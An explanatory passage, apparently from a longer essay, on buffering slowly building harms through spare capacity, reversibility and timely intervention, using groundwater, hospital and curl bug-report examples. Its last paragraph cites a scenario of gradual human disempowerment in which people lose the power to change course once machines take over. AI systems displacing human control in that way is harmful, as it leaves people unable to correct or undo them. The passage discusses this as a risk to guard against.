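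Extra capacity raises the load that a system can bear indefinitely. In the example, 10 more units of refill a year delay the shortfall by five years without making it worse, but the delay is only temporary if pumping keeps growing. The same is true of hiring more clerks or reviewers. Capacity also costs money every year and looks like waste when idle. Staffing it only when needed, as in the German hospitals, is cheaper.

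Making harm easier to reverse shortens it but doesn't delay it. If farmers can cut pumping by 10 units a year instead of 4, the shortfall lasts two years instead of five. They can also wait longer before acting, because they can stop safely with only a sixth of the water left. To stop that fast, they would have to store drought-tolerant seed and keep some fields that need no irrigation, even in years when both look wasteful. A hospital that wants to be able to work without its automated systems has to keep training staff in the work those systems normally do. This spending is hard to defend for the same reason as spare capacity. People may also take more risks if they believe they can always turn back.

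How much effort to put into each remedy depends on how far the harm can be undone. Abrams and colleagues distinguish changes that are effectively permanent, such as the loss of an ice sheet, from those that people can reverse at great cost, such as a murky lake, and those they can reverse fairly quickly. They recommend prevention for the first group, early intervention for the second and adjustment along the way for the third. Curl's maintainers could try one measure after another against worthless bug reports, because a failed attempt only wasted time. If people lost the power to change course, as in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the first clear harm could come too late to act on, so they would have to decide to slow down based on measurements of what they could still do without the machines.
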